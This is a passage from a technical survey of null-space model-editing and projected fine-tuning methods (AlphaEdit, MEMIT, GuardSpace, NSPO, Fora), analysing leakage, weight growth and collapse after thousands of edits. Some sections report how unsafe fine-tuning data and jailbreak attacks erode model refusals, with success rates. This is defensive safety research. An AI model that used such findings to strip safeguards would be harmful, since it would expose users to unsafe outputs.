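The extra normalization can, however, prevent an edit from reaching its target. AlphaEdit assumes that the whole change it makes to the output of W_out reaches the hidden state. Suppose W_out returns (10, 0) and the edit should add (0, 1). Without the extra normalization, the hidden state moves by exactly (0, 1). With it, the block's contribution changes from (1.41, 0) to (1.41, 0.14), so the hidden state moves by only about a seventh of the intended amount. If the edit should add (10, 0), the hidden state does not move at all, because doubling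 a vector does not change its normalized form.

The extra normalization can instead amplify an edit when the block's output is small. If W_out returns (0.1, 0) and the edit adds (0, 0.1), the contribution changes from (1.41, 0) to (1, 1), so the second coordinate moves ten times as far as intended. Leakage through an approximate null space would grow in the same way, so the normalization can weaken an approximate guarantee, although it cannot break an exact one.

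A missed target could also explain the lost specificity. If the normalization keeps edits from reaching their targets, AlphaEdit keeps computing large updates from the remaining gap with each new edit. These updates would leave the stored outputs unchanged but could change the outputs on many other prompts. This is a conjecture, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the normalization is the only cause.

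OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, provides evidence against the extra normalization as a complete explanation. It also normalizes the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state, yet *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficacy score of 0.96 for 2,000 MEMIT edits to the model. MEMIT converts the remaining gap into a weight change in the same way as AlphaEdit, so the extra normalization does not always prevent successful edits. The scale of the vectors or the choice of layers may matter. Suresh and Hariharan chose the layers for the newer models by a rule of thumb, at about 15% to 30% of the network's depth.

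The choice of stored inputs can also make an edited model fail, whatever its architecture. Kwon and colleagues made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B with two sets of stored inputs. The edited model solved 10.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when the stored inputs were Wikipedia text, and 79.9% when they were text the model had generated itself. The choice of stored inputs is unlikely to be the main problem in Gemma-2, though, because Wikipedia text protected encyclopedic knowledge well in their experiments, and Gemma-2 lost that kind of knowledge on CounterFact.

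The Phi-3 result provides little evidence about null-space editing, because the unedited model already scored close to chance on the test. Given "The capital of France is", it assigned Paris a probability of 0.00014 and Berlin 0.00017. Yet it wrote fluent and accurate text when Suresh and Hariharan let it continue freely.

They suggest that fused matrices are responsible. Phi-3 stores its query, key and value matrices as a single block, and does the same with two feed-forward matrices. But stacking matrices changes only their storage, since multiplying the block by a vector gives the same numbers as multiplying each matrix separately. AlphaEdit edits W_out, which is not fused, and the editing code addressed it correctly.

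The scoring is a more likely cause. Phi-3's tokenizer splits the answer " Paris", which starts with a space, into two tokens, and the first is just a space. A test that includes this extra space would give every city a tiny probability. Suresh and Hariharan also mention that Phi-3's training as a chat assistant may make it less likely to complete bare sentences, and they propose repeating the test with conversational prompts. AlphaEdit did have an effect on phi-1.5, an older model in the series, where Fang and colleagues measured an efficacy of 70.8%.

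## How leakage grows over thousands of sequential edits

Every edit adds some leakage, so a total that is harmless after one edit can become large after thousands. How fast the total grows depends mostly on whether the leaks point in the same direction. Edited models can fail after many sequential edits, but leakage is only one of several possible reasons.

### How small leaks add up

Let Δ1 to ΔT be the updates that T edits make to one matrix. The total change in the layer's outputs on the stored inputs is the sum of the separate leaks:

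E = Δ1K0 + Δ2K0 + … + ΔTK0

‖E‖² = the sum of all ‖ΔtK0‖² + 2 × the sum, over all pairs s < t, of ⟨ΔsK0, ΔtK0⟩

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in A and B. It is positive if two leaks point broadly the same way, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they point broadly opposite ways. Wu applies this rule, the telescoping identity, to changes in hidden states from one training task to the next.

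Suppose 2,000 edits leak 0.01 each. If the leaks all point the same way, the total is 2,000 × 0.01 = 20. If they are perpendicular to each other, their squared lengths add, and the total is √2,000 × 0.01, or about 0.45. If every second leak reverses the one before it, the total is zero.

Even slight alignment between leaks matters over a long run of edits. If every pair of leaks has a cosine of 0.01 (an angle of more than 89 degrees), the total is 2.05 instead of 0.45. After about 100 edits, the pairwise terms in the squared total exceed the sum of the squared individual leaks, and from then on the total grows almost in proportion to the number of edits.

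An edit that inserts one fact has the form Δt = rtqtᵀ, where rt is the direction in which it changes the output and qt depends on the new key. The pair term for two such edits is

(rsᵀrt) × (qsᵀK0K0ᵀqt)

Leaks from two edits reinforce each other most when the edits have similar keys and push the output in similar directions. Edits about the same subject have similar keys, and edits that give many subjects the same new answer may push the output in similar directions.

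Wu trained a 48-layer language model on seven tasks in turn and tracked its hidden states on unrelated mathematics problems. When Wu trained the same adapter throughout, the hidden states had moved by 46% of their original size after the first task and by 97% after the seventh. Perpendicular changes of the same sizes would have moved them by 130%, so later tasks undid some of the earlier change. These were seven training runs without a projector, so they are only a rough guide to thousands of small edits.

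### Why AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT

In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li measured accumulated leakage over 2,000 CounterFact edits to the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3 8B. Their leakage measure, applied to the sum of all updates, equals ‖E‖. AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout the run and was often higher than MEMIT's. The paper attributes this leakage to the approximate null space, since a cutoff of 0.02 lets every edit leak a little.

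AlphaEdit can leak more than MEMIT because, just below the cutoff, its penalty on weight changes is much smaller than MEMIT's.

For example, let a new key have a component of 3 along a direction whose averaged eigenvalue is 0.01, and a component of 1 along a direction whose averaged eigenvalue is 0.00001. Both directions are below the cutoff. MEMIT, with λ = 15,000, applies penalties of 150 and 0.15 to them, so it puts nearly the whole update in the direction that the stored inputs hardly use. AlphaEdit, with β = 1, applies a penalty of 1 to both, so its update follows the key and lies mostly in the direction that the stored inputs use more. Relative to the gap r between the wanted and the current output, the results are:

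| | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the intended change achieved | 91% | 87% |
| Size of the weight update | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Root-mean-square leak per stored input | 0.027 | 0.0027 |

AlphaEdit's update is a third the size of MEMIT's but leaks ten times as much, so a small weight change does not guarantee a small leak.

Liu, Liu and Li's measure holds the stored inputs fixed, so it leaves out input shift in every edited layer above the lowest. If W is such a layer's original weight matrix, D is the sum of all updates to W, and e is the shift in the layer's input, the layer's actual output change also includes (W + D)e.

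The term De can grow faster than the leakage because both D and e grow during the run. If each grows linearly with the number of edits, their product can grow quadratically, and even if each grows only with the square root, the product can grow linearly. Leakage on fixed inputs may therefore increasingly understate the damage.

### How a record of earlier edits limits the total

An editor can slow this growth by taking its earlier edits into account. AlphaEdit does so through the matrix Kp. For MEMIT, Liu, Liu and Li compare these two versions of edit number t:

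Without history: rtktᵀ(ktktᵀ + λK0K0ᵀ)⁻¹

With history: rtktᵀ(ktktᵀ + the sum of all earlier ksksᵀ + λK0K0ᵀ)⁻¹

In the experiments, the extra term protected both earlier edits and the model's general ability. The second effect is less obvious because the term contains no stored inputs.

They explain this by proving that the total weight change, ‖Δ1 + … + ΔT‖, is smaller with the history term than without it. The theorem assumes that edits do not conflict, meaning that ⟨Δs, Δt⟩ is never negative. This excludes cases where one edit reverses another and returns the weights to where they were.

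The history term penalizes changes in the direction of every earlier key, so later edits change the weights less in those directions. In an extreme case, 2,000 edits all have the same key of length one and the same gap r, and the identity matrix stands in for λK0K0ᵀ. Without history, each edit adds r/2, for a total of 1,000r. With history, edit t adds only r/(t + 1), for a total of about 7.2r. If all the keys were perpendicular, the history term would change nothing and the two totals would be equal, so the theorem's strict inequality requires some overlap between keys.

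The theorem limits the weight change, not the leakage. Liu, Liu and Li also claim that leakage cannot decrease if edits do not conflict, but that assumption alone doesn't guarantee it. For example, the one-row updates (1, 1) and (1, −0.5) have a positive inner product of 0.5, so they do not conflict. If the eigenvalues along the two coordinates are 0.0001 and 0.01, leakage is 0.10 after the first update and falls to 0.05 after the second. Leakage is at most √τ times the size of the weight change, where τ is the eigenvalue cutoff. A smaller weight change lowers this limit, so the history term should usually help.

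The history term works much less well when many edits have similar keys. Editors normally use the key at the last token of the subject, which differs from one subject to the next. Liu, Liu and Li also tried the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". The table shows the efficacy of their own editor on LLaMA-3 8B, measured as the percentage of edits that make the new answer the most probable one.

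| Token that supplies the key | History term | After 300 edits | After 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| Subject | No | 79.7 | 0 |
| End of prompt | Yes | 54.7 | 0 |
| End of prompt | No | 26.3 | 0 |

They expect the same difficulty when many edits concern one subject. CounterFact hides this problem because each of its edits has a different subject.

Shrinking every update does not adequately replace a record of earlier edits. Liu, Liu and Li tried doubling MEMIT's λ, replacing the earlier keys with random ones, and setting the small entries of each update to zero. All three reduced the total weight change somewhat, but fewer edits took effect.

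### AlphaEdit at 10,000 edits

Even with its history term, AlphaEdit eventually fails. Suresh and Hariharan extended their reproducibility study to 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100. They found AlphaEdit stable up to about 3,000 edits, the longest run in the original paper. At 5,000, its efficacy on CounterFact was close to 50% in all four models they tested:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
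|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan count an edit as effective if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. A model that had lost both facts would score about 50%, so these scores at 5,000 edits are no better than chance. Such a model would score near zero on the stricter measure in *BetaEdit*.

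They also tested general abilities after every 1,000 edits. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a text. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound harmful. LLaMA-3 8B started with the best scores on all three, measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
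| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 7,000 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The XSTest score drops suddenly and then stays at exactly 0.33. A model that treats every prompt alike would get this score if the test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and averaged F1 over the two classes. The edited model has probably stopped distinguishing between them, but the score would be the same whether it refuses everything or answers everything.

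Efficacy does not reliably indicate general ability. After 2,000 edits, LLaMA-3.2 3B had an efficacy of 97.5%, but its MMLU score had fallen from 0.54 to 0.09. After 5,000 edits, LLaMA-3 8B still had most of its MMLU score, although its efficacy was at chance.

GPT-J's recovery from 48.3% efficacy after 5,000 edits to 97.8% after 10,000 is hard to believe. The second 5,000 edits concern other subjects, so they don't insert the first 5,000 facts again. Even if all the later edits worked, an overall efficacy of 97.8% would require at least 95.7% of the first 5,000 to be working again. Later updates would have had to cancel almost all the accumulated damage. GPT-J's general abilities also show no collapse at 5,000 edits, where its BoolQ score was 0.68, compared with 0.73 at 4,000 and 0.66 at 6,000. A faulty measurement or a failed run at 5,000 edits seems more likely, and Suresh and Hariharan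 leave open whether the recovery is real.

Other experiments cast doubt on the drop at 5,000 edits in the two older models. Liu, Liu and Li made 5,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J one at a time and found 95.9% efficacy, even with their stricter measure. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, report 97.1% for GPT-2 XL after 5,000 edits, but they made these edits in a single round, which may be easier than many successive batches.

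AlphaEdit's failure on LLaMA-3 8B is better established, since Liu, Liu and Li also found that its efficacy had fallen to zero by 5,000 edits. The later rise in efficacy to 69.4% does not mean that the model had recovered, because its MMLU score was then only 0.11. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* that AlphaEdit's efficacy on LLaMA-3 8B was 66.3% after all 20,877 CounterFact edits, although the model's general abilities had collapsed within the first few thousand.

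The official AlphaEdit code has a bug in its text-generation function. When the function processes several prompts together, it sets the initial context to the length of the shortest, which may misalign the stored attention states of the longer ones and so affect the generated text. Suresh and Hariharan replaced the function, and the unedited models' scores moved closer to the published values. The edited models still generated incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits. Either editing damages free text in a way that doesn't show up in efficacy or specificity, or the code has another bug. The generation bug can't explain the fall in efficacy, because the code computes efficacy from probabilities without generating any text.

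### How the edited weights grow

Liu, Zhu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in the size of the weights. They start with a simple editor that changes the output for one key k from v_old to v_new and leaves the outputs for all perpendicular inputs alone. For such an edit,

‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The squared Frobenius norm of W is the sum of a part along k, equal to ‖Wk‖²/‖k‖², and a part perpendicular to k. The edit replaces the first part and keeps the second, so the norm grows whenever the new output vector for k is longer than the old one.

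Larger weights then produce longer output vectors. The editor starts its search for a target from the layer's current output and adds a correction, so longer outputs lead to longer targets, which make the weights larger still. In their measurements, as the squared size of the weights grew, the squared length of the targets rose faster than that of the old outputs. The weights then grow by a roughly constant percentage per edit. If their squared size grew by 0.1% per edit, it would reach 7.4 times its original value after 2,000 edits and 148 times after 5,000.

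During MEMIT editing, the weights grew almost exponentially in both LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-J. AlphaEdit's formula doesn't satisfy the equation exactly because of its projector and penalties, but the weights it edited also grew rapidly before it failed.

To test the explanation, Liu, Zhu and colleagues rescaled each target vector to the typical length of targets in the unedited model and kept its direction. They defined collapse as the first checkpoint where the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity is 60% or less.

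| Model | Editor | Collapse without rescaling | Collapse with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | MEMIT | 400 edits | 1,500 edits |
| LLaMA-3 8B | AlphaEdit | 4,000 edits | None in 20,877 edits |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 1,600 edits | 3,200 edits |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 17,000 edits | None in 20,877 edits |

Rescaling delays collapse without making individual edits less likely to take effect. Of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, each made to a fresh copy of LLaMA-3 8B, 99% took effect with rescaling and 98% without it.

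MEMIT also changed the hidden representations of 1,000 factual prompts that it had not edited. After 100 edits, the average representation had moved and the spread had increased, and after 500 edits both changes were much larger. With rescaling, the representations stayed close to their original positions. Later layers in the model edited without rescaling thus received inputs unlike those in training, which is a large input shift.

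### Weighing the explanations

Excessive growth of the updates and weights has the strongest experimental support of the four explanations for collapse, and an exhausted null space has the weakest. Leakage and input shift are harder to judge because both increase as updates get larger.

**Growing weights.** If update size matters, a run of larger edits should fail sooner than an equally long run of smaller ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this by sorting 4,000 edits by the size of the update each required in the original model. After 1,500 AlphaEdit edits, the combined score was 82.8% with the smallest first and 54.7% with the largest first. Rescaling the targets reduced this gap from 28 points to 3. This fits Yang and colleagues' experiments, in which AlphaEdit's size penalty mattered more than its projector.

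However, the rescaling experiments don't show how the growth causes damage, because shorter targets also produce smaller updates. Smaller updates leak less and shift the inputs of later layers less.

**Leakage.** If leakage on the stored inputs is the main cause, an editor that penalizes it should outlast one that doesn't, even if its weight changes are larger. Liu, Liu and Li gave MEMIT the same kind of history term as AlphaEdit and compared their efficacy after 5,000 CounterFact edits:

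| Model | MEMIT with history | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 87.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3 | 0 |
| GPT-J | 74.5 | 95.9 |

The first two models fit the leakage explanation, but GPT-J doesn't. Liu, Liu and Li's corrected method restores a leakage penalty to AlphaEdit and extends the projector to earlier edits. On LLaMA-3 8B, efficacy after 5,000 edits was zero with either change alone and 89.0% with both, so penalizing leakage on the stored inputs wasn't enough to prevent the collapse. Both changes also restrict the updates, so the result doesn't separate the effect of leakage from that of update size.

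The MEMIT results also suggest that much of the stability AlphaEdit is known for comes from the history term. In experiments by Liu, Zhu and colleagues on LLaMA-3 8B, ordinary MEMIT, which lacks this term, collapsed after 400 edits. MEMIT with the term but no projector still worked after 5,000.

AlphaEdit's projector permits edits in more than 14,000 directions in each edited layer of LLaMA-3 8B. Because the projector never changes, earlier edits can fill these directions only through the history term, and each edit adds at most one direction per layer, so 5,000 edits can't use them all. This counts against Suresh and Hariharan's suggestion that the drop near 5,000 edits may occur because AlphaEdit runs out of permitted directions. GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 input directions per layer, yet it still worked after 5,000 edits in Sugawara and Okada's experiment.

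Running out of perpendicular directions would not cause a sudden failure either. Wu cites a lower limit on how much m directions must overlap in a space of q dimensions. Their average squared cosine is at least

(m − q)/(q(m − 1))

For 10,000 edits in 6,400 dimensions, this is about 0.00006, which is less than the overlap of random directions (1/6,400, or about 0.00016). Real keys may be concentrated in far fewer dimensions and so may overlap much more, but the resulting problems would start early and grow gradually.

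Running out of free directions also does not explain why LLaMA-3 8B lost abilities it had before editing. When one layer ran out of free directions in Saha and colleagues' experiments, its weights stopped changing, so it could learn nothing more but also forgot nothing more. LLaMA-3 8B's weights must have kept changing in harmful ways.

The input-shift explanation predicts that editing several layers does more harm than each layer's leakage on its fixed stored inputs would suggest. Sugawara and Okada provide indirect evidence that the shift is large. They split 5,000 edits among ten copies of GPT-2 XL, with 500 different facts for each copy, and merged the resulting AlphaEdit updates. They prove that the merged update equals the one from editing all the facts together if the keys are the same in both procedures.

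With five edited layers, the merged update differed from the joint one by 45% on average, and the difference grew from the lowest edited layer to the highest. The difference was 1.8% when only one layer was edited, so most of the mismatch came from edits in lower layers changing the keys of higher ones. The mismatch had a modest effect on behavior. After merging, 94.7% of the edits took effect, compared with 97.1% after joint editing.

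These figures, though, are for the keys of the new facts, not those of the stored inputs. To test whether input shift causes collapse, researchers would have to run the stored text through the edited model at regular intervals and compare the output changes with the leakage on the original keys.

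## Fine-tuning many layers while preserving safety or general ability

A fact editor computes an update from a formula and adds it to a few matrices. Fine-tuning takes many small gradient steps and usually changes many more matrices. AlphaEdit changes five matrices in LLaMA-3 8B, while one method below changes 196 in a much smaller model. The editing formula also penalizes large updates. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so how far the weights move depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

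Null-space methods for fine-tuning often compute each layer's projector once, before training. *Unifying Search and Recommendation in LLMs via Gradient Multi-Subspace Tuning* (2026) does this on the grounds that the projector depends only on general knowledge, which the method samples by running general text through the original model. But once training has changed the lower layers, the same text produces different inputs to the higher layers.

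The guarantee starts to fail when null spaces are approximate or some trained parameters are unconstrained, because the inputs to upper layers then drift away from the ones their projectors were built for. A large number of training steps does not break it by itself.

Training a single layer avoids this drift. *Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) trains only the last linear layer between an image encoder and a language model. It freezes that layer's bias and everything before the layer, so a given image produces exactly the same input to the trained layer at every stage. However, everything the model learns has to fit into one matrix.

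### What projecting a low-rank adapter protects

Multiplying a low-rank adapter BA on the right by a projector P gives an update BAP that has no effect on the stored inputs if the null space is exact.

In the two-dimensional layer with the stored input k = (1, 2), let B be the column (1, −1) and A the row (3, 1). Without a projector, Ak = 5 and the adapter changes the output on k by (5, −5). With the projector P, AP = (2, −1) and APk = 2 − 2 = 0. The output on k then stays the same for any A and B because Pk = 0.

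The optimizer can't undo this constraint, because the product still ends in P even if Adam rescales the gradients of A and B or weight decay shrinks the two matrices. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) achieves the same with an update of the form BCNᵀ, where the columns of N are a fixed basis of the estimated null space and training changes only B and C.

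Constraining the two factors separately is weaker than constraining the full matrix. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) freeze the entries of each factor that matter most for safety. They note that this loses the exact constraints of their full-matrix method, because the update depends on the product of the factors.

Multiplying by a projector on the left instead limits the directions in which the output can change, but the output on a stored input can still change. In the example, PBAk is (6, −3). SaLoRA, an earlier safety method, uses this kind of projection to keep the adapter's output away from features linked to safety. When Kim and colleagues tested it on three Llama models, jailbreak attacks succeeded slightly more often after SaLoRA than after ordinary adapter training (9.4% against 8.2%, 6.6% against 5.8%, and 48.4%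 against 47.5%).

Projecting on the input side still does not limit the size of B. For the nearby input (1.1, 2), the output changes by (0.2, −0.2), as before. If training makes B ten times larger, the change becomes (2, −2), although the output on k is still unchanged. The input shift of 0.1 could come from a new prompt or from an adapter in a lower layer, and the projector does not limit it in either case.

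### GuardSpace: keeping refusals

GuardSpace, a safety method from Zhang and colleagues, stores the inputs that 520 harmful prompts produce at each adapted layer. The paper names RealToxicityPrompts as the source of these prompts but links to a different collection, SORRY-Bench. GuardSpace computes the projectors once and trains only the adapters. The paper doesn't specify which matrices carry adapters in GuardSpace, but in the methods it compares against, they are the query and value matrices of attention.

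GuardSpace also chooses the adapters' initial values. It splits each weight matrix into components, ranks them by how much they contribute to the outputs on harmful prompts, and builds the initial adapter from the 128 that contribute least. It then subtracts the adapter's initial update, BAP, from the frozen weights so that the model is unchanged when training begins.

The paper proves the layerwise guarantee for each adapted layer. Its experiments are demanding because 100 of the 1,000 training examples are unsafe. The table shows results after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first column of figures is the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful prompts that the model had not seen. AsFT, the strongest competing method on average, penalizes weight changes that deviate from the direction in which safety training had moved the model.

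| Model | Training | Unsafe responses | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | None | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | Ordinary adapter | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama-2 7B | AsFT | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | None | 4.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | Ordinary adapter | 30.0 | 66.4 |
| Qwen-2 7B | AsFT | 7.2 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-2 7B | GuardSpace | 3.2 | 65.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | None | 2.0 | 77.2 |
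| Gemma-2 9B | Ordinary adapter | 50.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemma-2 9B | AsFT | 4.8 | 74.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B | GuardSpace | 2.8 | 70.2 |

The projector clearly matters here, more than it seems to in AlphaEdit. On Llama-2, removing it raised the share of unsafe responses from 3.6% to 52.0%, while replacing the special starting point with an ordinary one raised it only to 5.2%. In a test with another set of harmful prompts, attacks almost never succeeded during eight passes through the training data when the projector was used, but without it their success rate rose above 20% after six or seven passes.

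A likely reason is that the projector P stops the model from learning much from the unsafe examples. An example with input x changes the weights along δxᵀ, and projection turns this update into δ(Px)ᵀ. If the inputs from unsafe examples lie in much the same directions as those from the stored prompts, Px is small and so is the update. This would limit learning even if the projector did not hold the outputs exactly fixed.

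GuardSpace meets two conditions of the checklist. Only the adapters change, and the constraint is part of the update that the weights receive.

Its null spaces are probably approximate. The paper keeps only eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero and mentions no cutoff. But the query and value matrices of Llama-2 7B have 4,096 inputs, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each already give 4,160 vectors, which would leave little or no exact null space in most layers. If P were zero everywhere, the adapters would do nothing and GSM8K accuracy would have stayed at 13.8%, so the code presumably treats small eigenvalues as zero.

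The other two conditions concern which inputs the method stores. GuardSpace collects them from the prompts, so they don't cover the tokens of the refusal, which become inputs as the model writes. They don't exactly cover new harmful prompts either. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of new prompts by measuring how often the model's responses were unsafe. With 120 stored prompts, 24.8% of responses were unsafe, and with more than 220 the figure settled at 4% to 6%. They did not measure how much any layer's outputs changed.

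### NSPO: keeping general abilities during safety training

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* uses reinforcement learning to make a model safer. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm, GRPO, penalizes moving away from the original model's probabilities. The new method, NSPO, drops this penalty and projects the gradient instead.

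NSPO stores inputs from 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and code data, sets the cutoff at 0.0005, and computes the projectors once, before training. The paper derives the method for a generic linear layer in an attention or feed-forward block, but does not specify which matrices the experiments project or whether the remaining parameters stay frozen.

The paper proves three results about a single layer: a step of plain gradient descent along the projected gradient leaves the layer's outputs on the stored inputs unchanged, projection never makes the gradient larger, and a small enough step does not worsen the safety objective. Only the first result concerns preservation. The paper concludes from it that training does not degrade general abilities, which extends a result about one layer to the whole model without justification, as Fang and colleagues did for AlphaEdit.

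The results are still good. In the table, the HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns show the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful response, and the last two columns show accuracy on mathematics. DPO-S trains only on safety preferences, BFPO trains on safety and helpfulness together, and W-DOOR combines training on refusals with unlearning of harmful answers.

| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | MATH |
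|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | None | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 27.6 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | DPO-S | 5.7 | 14.8 | 62.6 | 22.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 78.3 | 28.1 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

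DPO-S and W-DOOR improved safety but greatly reduced mathematical ability, while NSPO improved safety with almost no loss in mathematics. NSPO's largest loss on any of seven ability tests was 2.9 points, on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval with LLaMA-3, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 2.67%. Comparing NSPO with GRPO isolates the projector's contribution. GRPO without its penalty made the models safe but damaged their abilities, and adding the penalty preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety.

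NSPO meets the checklist less well than GuardSpace because it projects the gradient, so the optimizer can still alter the update afterwards. Weight decay hardly matters, since at NSPO's settings it shrinks the weights by one part in 100 million per step. Adam's rescaling could matter much more. When Chavan and colleagues projected only the gradient in their small experiment, 69% of the weight change ended up in protected directions. The NSPO paper does not report this share or name its optimizer.

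The null spaces are approximate by design. As expected, lowering their cutoff preserved abilities better but made the safety training less effective. Storing more samples had the same two effects. Some of the stored samples come from the same sources as the tests, since the mathematics samples are from GSM8K. The results on MATH and on the code test are therefore better evidence that protection extends to new kinds of question.

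The paper's plots of hidden states for general prompts before and after training suggest that the whole-network guarantee fails. In Qwen2.5, these states shifted about as much under NSPO as under GRPO with its penalty, whereas under an exact guarantee they would not shift at all on stored prompts. The plots are rough evidence because they use t-SNE, which distorts distances when it reduces many dimensions to two. Still, the hidden states evidently moved while the test scores stayed almost the same.

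### Fora: protecting one chosen ability

Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, protect a single ability, such as translation, while a model learns something else. They run 500 to 1,000 examples of the ability through the model, without the correct answers, and find the 16 directions in which each layer's inputs are largest. They compute these directions once. The update to each weight matrix is

ΔW = P_U M P_Q + U₂DV₂ᵀ

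M is an unrestricted matrix that training adjusts. P_Q removes the 16 protected input directions, and P_U keeps M from changing the output along the 100 directions that the original matrix amplifies most. The second term uses the diagonal matrix D to rescale each of the original matrix's remaining components separately. Zhou and Xie deliberately let this term act on protected inputs so that the protected ability has some room to adapt.

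The paper applies the method to all 196 attention and feed-forward matrices in the 28 blocks of Qwen3-1.7B. These matrices hold about 1.4 billion weights, but the paper reports about 1.7 billion trained parameters, the size of the whole model, so it is unclear whether the embeddings also change.

Zhou and Xie prove that the first term has no effect on any vector that lies entirely within the 16 directions. This is weaker than the layerwise guarantee. Most inputs to these layers have 2,048 entries, and a real input almost always has a component outside the 16 directions. If those directions held 90% of an input's squared length, the part outside them would still have 32% of its length. The second term can change the output even for the part within the 16 directions.

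Before the experiments, Zhou and Xie trained the models on the ability they wanted to protect. They measure translation by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct text better, and mathematics by accuracy on GSM8K. COGS tests how well a model turns sentences into logical formulas. The "weight directions" column shows results for a variant that protects the input directions each matrix amplifies most, instead of those the ability uses.

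| Protected ability | New task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight directions | Fora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (perplexity) | COGS | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| Translation (perplexity) | GSM8K | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| Mathematics (accuracy) | Translation | 49.7 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 48.8 |

Fora learned the new tasks about as well as ordinary fine-tuning, apart from a slightly lower translation score in the last row. Its advantage in preserving the old abilities was small, but it appeared in all 15 pairs of runs when Zhou and Xie repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The comparison with weight directions also supports choosing the protected directions from the ability's own inputs.

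It is less clear that the protection is specific to the chosen ability. In the mathematics experiment, protecting 4 directions worked as well as protecting 64. A few directions may dominate the inputs for nearly any text, and protecting them might slow changes to every ability. A projector built from unrelated text would test this. Zhou and Xie plan to try random directions instead, but these would account for so little of the inputs that the result would not show whether the protection is specific.

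As in GuardSpace, the constraint on M is built into the update, so AdamW can't break it. The other conditions hold only loosely or not at all. The null space is a coarse approximation, the second term has no input constraint, and the stored inputs omit the model's answer tokens. The second term did no measurable harm in the main experiments, but when Zhou and Xie trained it alone on another set of mathematics problems, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 49.7% to 23.7%.

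### Fixed projectors and the length of training

None of the three methods satisfies the whole checklist, yet all three largely preserved the behavior they were meant to protect. One reason may be that the weights changed little. The error from applying the updated weights to shifted inputs is the product of the weight update and the input shift. If the update is 1% of the weights' normal scale and the shift is 1% of the inputs', the product is about 0.01%, though it grows quickly as both increase.

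In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the change in a layer's output into the effect of new weights and the effect of shifted inputs. They leave out the product of the weight change and the input shift because it is negligible for small changes. They argue that constraining the weights alone cannot preserve safety, so they combine a fixed projector with a penalty on changes in the model's internal features on harmful prompts. Training recomputes these features with the current weights, so the penalty responds to input shift, which a fixed projector cannot do. Their argument is right for practical methods but too strong for the exact case, where constraints in every layer also prevent the inputs from shifting.

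The runs that support fixed projectors were also short. Fora trained on 1,000 examples in batches of 64, and its best models came after one to five passes through the data, or about 16 to 80 steps. NSPO's runs took about four hours at 85 to 102 seconds per step, or roughly 140 to 170 steps. GuardSpace would have taken 1,250 steps if it followed the same schedule as the methods it was compared with. None of the three papers compares a fixed projector with one recomputed during training, so their results provide little evidence about runs of many thousands of steps.

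## Measuring whether protected behaviour survived

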